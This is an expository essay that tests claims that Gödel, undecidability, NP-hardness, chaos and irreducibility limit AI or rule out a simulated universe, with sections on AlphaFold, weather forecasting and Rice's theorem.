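A 2025 press release, UBC Okanagan's *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* (2025), reported a mathematical proof that our universe cannot be a simulation. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) give the argument in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*:

1. A final theory of physics would be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply.
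2. Some truths are therefore unprovable in it. By a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, it also cannot define truth for its own statements. By Chaitin's theorem, as they state it, it cannot settle any statement whose complexity is above a certain bound.
3. Some of these unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. A complete account of nature therefore needs truths that no program can list. People can reach such truths, they add, citing Lucas and Penrose.
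5. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave these truths out.

Chaitin's theorem shows that a formal system cannot prove that a particular string has high complexity. It does not make complex statements undecidable, as Franzén's example of "n = n" shows, because that statement is provable however complex n is. A simulation can store a random string that describes a black hole and calculate what happens next without proving that the string is complex.

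The argument also confuses proving things about a world with running it. A computer runs the Game of Life by applying the rules, without settling whether a pattern will die out. *Provability vs. Execution* uses the same game to argue that undecidability would prevent a simulation only if getting from one state to the next required solving an undecidable problem. Hossenfelder, quoted in Skeptophilia's *The incomplete algorithm* (2025), objects that nobody has measured a provably uncomputable quantity, so the paper behind the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. The undecidable problems that paper cites from physics, such as the spectral gap, require infinitely large systems. She also wonders whether the lack of uncomputable measurements is a sign that we do live in a simulation, but it is weak evidence because an ordinary universe with computable laws would look the same.

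The 2026 *Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything”* explains that the argument's claim is about nature, not human minds, so it does not matter whether human reasoning is consistent. It says that nature must either contain non-algorithmic truths or be inconsistent. This leaves out the possibility that nature consistently follows computable rules while some general truths about the results have no proof. Even an uncomputable process in nature would rule out only simulations on computers like ours, since nobody knows what a computer could do in a universe with different laws.

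### Ceilings on AI from undecidability

A 2026 Indian Express editorial suggested that Gödel's theorems might limit superintelligent AI because language models rely on statistics, which is a formal system. But a program that uses statistics can state things that are not theorems of statistics. Any fixed program that never asserts a falsehood does miss some mathematical truths, as does a mathematician who works only from ZF. The theorems do not show that an AI would stop near the point people have reached.

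Bulin (2025) proves in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability* that if a computer could solve an undecidable problem using the output of some component, that output must be uncomputable. This is correct, since otherwise a computer could calculate the output first and then solve the problem. Bulin concludes that nobody can, in general, even approximate an undecidable system by modelling its parts. The Game of Life is a counterexample. Each cell's next state depends on nine cells and is easy to work out, although some questions about the whole grid are undecidable. The theorem is also about exact answers, so it implies nothing about approximations.

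In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) uses Gödel's theorem and chaos to argue that no AI system can calculate, for every environment, how far ahead it can predict. That may well be true, but weather forecasters routinely estimate how far ahead they can predict by comparing past forecasts with what happened. Ganguly also suggests that these limits explain why long chains of reasoning "inevitably degrade", even in highly capable systems. Small errors grow in a chaotic system because nothing removes them, but a proof checker can catch a mistake at the step where it occurs, so a checked proof does not become less reliable as it gets longer.

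Similar arguments concern hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models make confidently. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, recounts that Xu and colleagues proved that no language model can learn every computable function, and concluded that every model will sometimes hallucinate. Suzuki and colleagues proved that enough good training data can make hallucinations negligibly rare. Both results can be true because a model can fail on questions that almost nobody asks. Karpowicz's theorems are narrower than the title suggests. For example, the first applies only when a model's components compete to assert the same fact, and Karpowicz notes that the results do not prove that every model or every query must fail.

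### Protein folding

People can also wrongly conclude that a problem is hopeless because no fast method solves every case of it. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, that folds into a particular shape, which biologists want to predict from the sequence. In 1985 the biophysicist Ken Dill proposed a drastically simplified model in which each link either avoids water or does not, and the chain runs along the points of a regular grid. The best fold brings together the most pairs of water-avoiding links. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can find the best fold for every chain.

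Real proteins are far more complicated than Dill's model, but in a 2020 international test DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted their shapes with a typical error of about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom. The next year DeepMind reported confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, and many of the others probably have no fixed shape.

AlphaFold does not contradict the proofs. They rely on specially designed chains whose best fold encodes the answer to another hard problem, such as packing items of different sizes into boxes. Natural chains are different, because evolution favours proteins that fold quickly and reliably. If no physical process could quickly find a chain's best fold, the chain would not reach it in a cell either. Evolution also leaves clues to a protein's shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies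 a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins from many species shows which parts lie close together. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 known structures how to use these clues, and it does not search for the best fold.

Biologists also do not need a perfect answer. Even in Dill's model, William Hart and Sorin Istrail found a fast method that always produces a fold with roughly three-eighths of the best possible number of contacts. An engineer designing new proteins can avoid chains whose shapes are hard to predict. NP-hardness would still be an obstacle for anyone, including a superhuman AI, who needed the exact best fold of an arbitrary chain.

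### Laplace's demon

The opposite mistake is to assume that enough intelligence removes every limit. The classic image of such an intelligence is the one Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814, now known as Laplace's demon. It knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and can analyse all this information, so it foresees the entire future. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the demon as the height of optimism about what physicists might forecast.

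Intelligence supplies only part of what Laplace's demon has. It makes the analysis possible and helps in discovering the forces, but the positions have to be measured. Laplace himself wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the demon, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023). Quantum theory later limited what even the demon could predict. Hawking points out that the wave function at one time still determines the wave function at every later time, but he calls this only half of the determinism that Laplace had in mind.

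### Chaos and the ceilings on skill

Heninger and Johnson wrote their essay for AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI. They define a superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability or computing power while still obeying the laws of physics, and ask where it would have little room to outdo people. One case is a task that people already do almost perfectly, such as playing tic-tac-toe. The other is a task so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, and their example is predicting chaotic systems.

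They argue that some uncertainty always remains, because instruments have finite precision, calculations involve rounding, outside forces affect the system, and atoms are subject to heat and quantum effects. In a chaotic system this uncertainty grows exponentially, so even large improvements in measurement extend a forecast only slightly. This part is right, and it applies to any mind in our universe. They also accept that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable, though not when those statistics change chaotically.

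Their figure for the weather is less reliable. They write that after about ten days simulations become useless and do worse than guesses from historical climate data. This describes single forecasts made with present methods, and even then the reason is partly statistical. If the temperature on a given date has variance σ², always guessing the average gives an average squared error of σ². A forecast that has lost all information is like a random draw from the same climate, so its error is 2σ². But averaging 50 such forecasts reduces the error to 1.02σ². Forecasters already run that many, so even with no information left, their average does almost as well as the climate average. The atmosphere's own limit is usually estimated at two to three weeks, so ten days is not the limit for a superhuman forecaster.

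Heninger and Johnson add that intelligence is much less useful without better predictions to plan with. But a controller who can observe a system and correct it only needs to predict as far as her next correction, however far ahead she plans. That correction must come within the prediction horizon. For example, a pilot can cross an ocean through turbulence that nobody could forecast an hour ahead.

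This matters for their suggestion that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. They show that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but leave open whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny uncertainties into differences in behaviour. Even if it does, a persuader in conversation sees each reply and can adjust the next sentence. Chaos offers more protection when someone has to act once and wait, cannot observe the system well enough, or has too few ways to influence it. For example, an AI that could not revise a policy for twenty years would have little use for its ability to make corrections.

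### Wolfram on AI and science

In his 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that AI cannot solve science because many natural processes are computationally irreducible. He trained neural networks on several such tasks. A network trained on the motion of three bodies under gravity predicted simple paths well but failed on complicated ones. He still expects AI to help find "pockets" of reducibility, where shortcuts exist.

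If a process is irreducible, an AI has to simulate it or observe it, so some discoveries will take time however clever the AI is. But nobody has proved that any particular natural process is irreducible, and one network's failure is weak evidence that no shortcut exists. Irreducibility would also limit people as much as machines, so it doesn't show that AI will do no better than human scientists.

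Scientists often do not need to know the full course of a process. To simulate a protein atom by atom, a computer has to advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so a fold that takes a thousandth of a second requires about a trillion steps. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without simulating those steps. Its prediction is approximate and does not show how the protein folded, but the shape is enough for many purposes in biology and medicine.

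### Four questions to ask

Suppose somebody claims that no AI could ever certify software as safe because, by Rice's theorem, safety is undecidable. Four questions help in judging claims like this.

1. *Does the theorem cover every case, or the case in question?* Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, so it leaves open whether someone can certify a particular one. Brady's failed prediction about S(5) also concerned a single case.
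2. *Does it rule out exact answers, or good approximations too?* It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that sometimes outputs "don't know".
3. *Does it limit one system, or all of them?* Gödel's theorem limits each formal system separately, but Rice's theorem limits every algorithm at once, so a better AI would not escape it.
4. *Would a different mind face the same limit?* Human reviewers have no method that works for every program either, so the theorem is no reason to trust them more than an AI.
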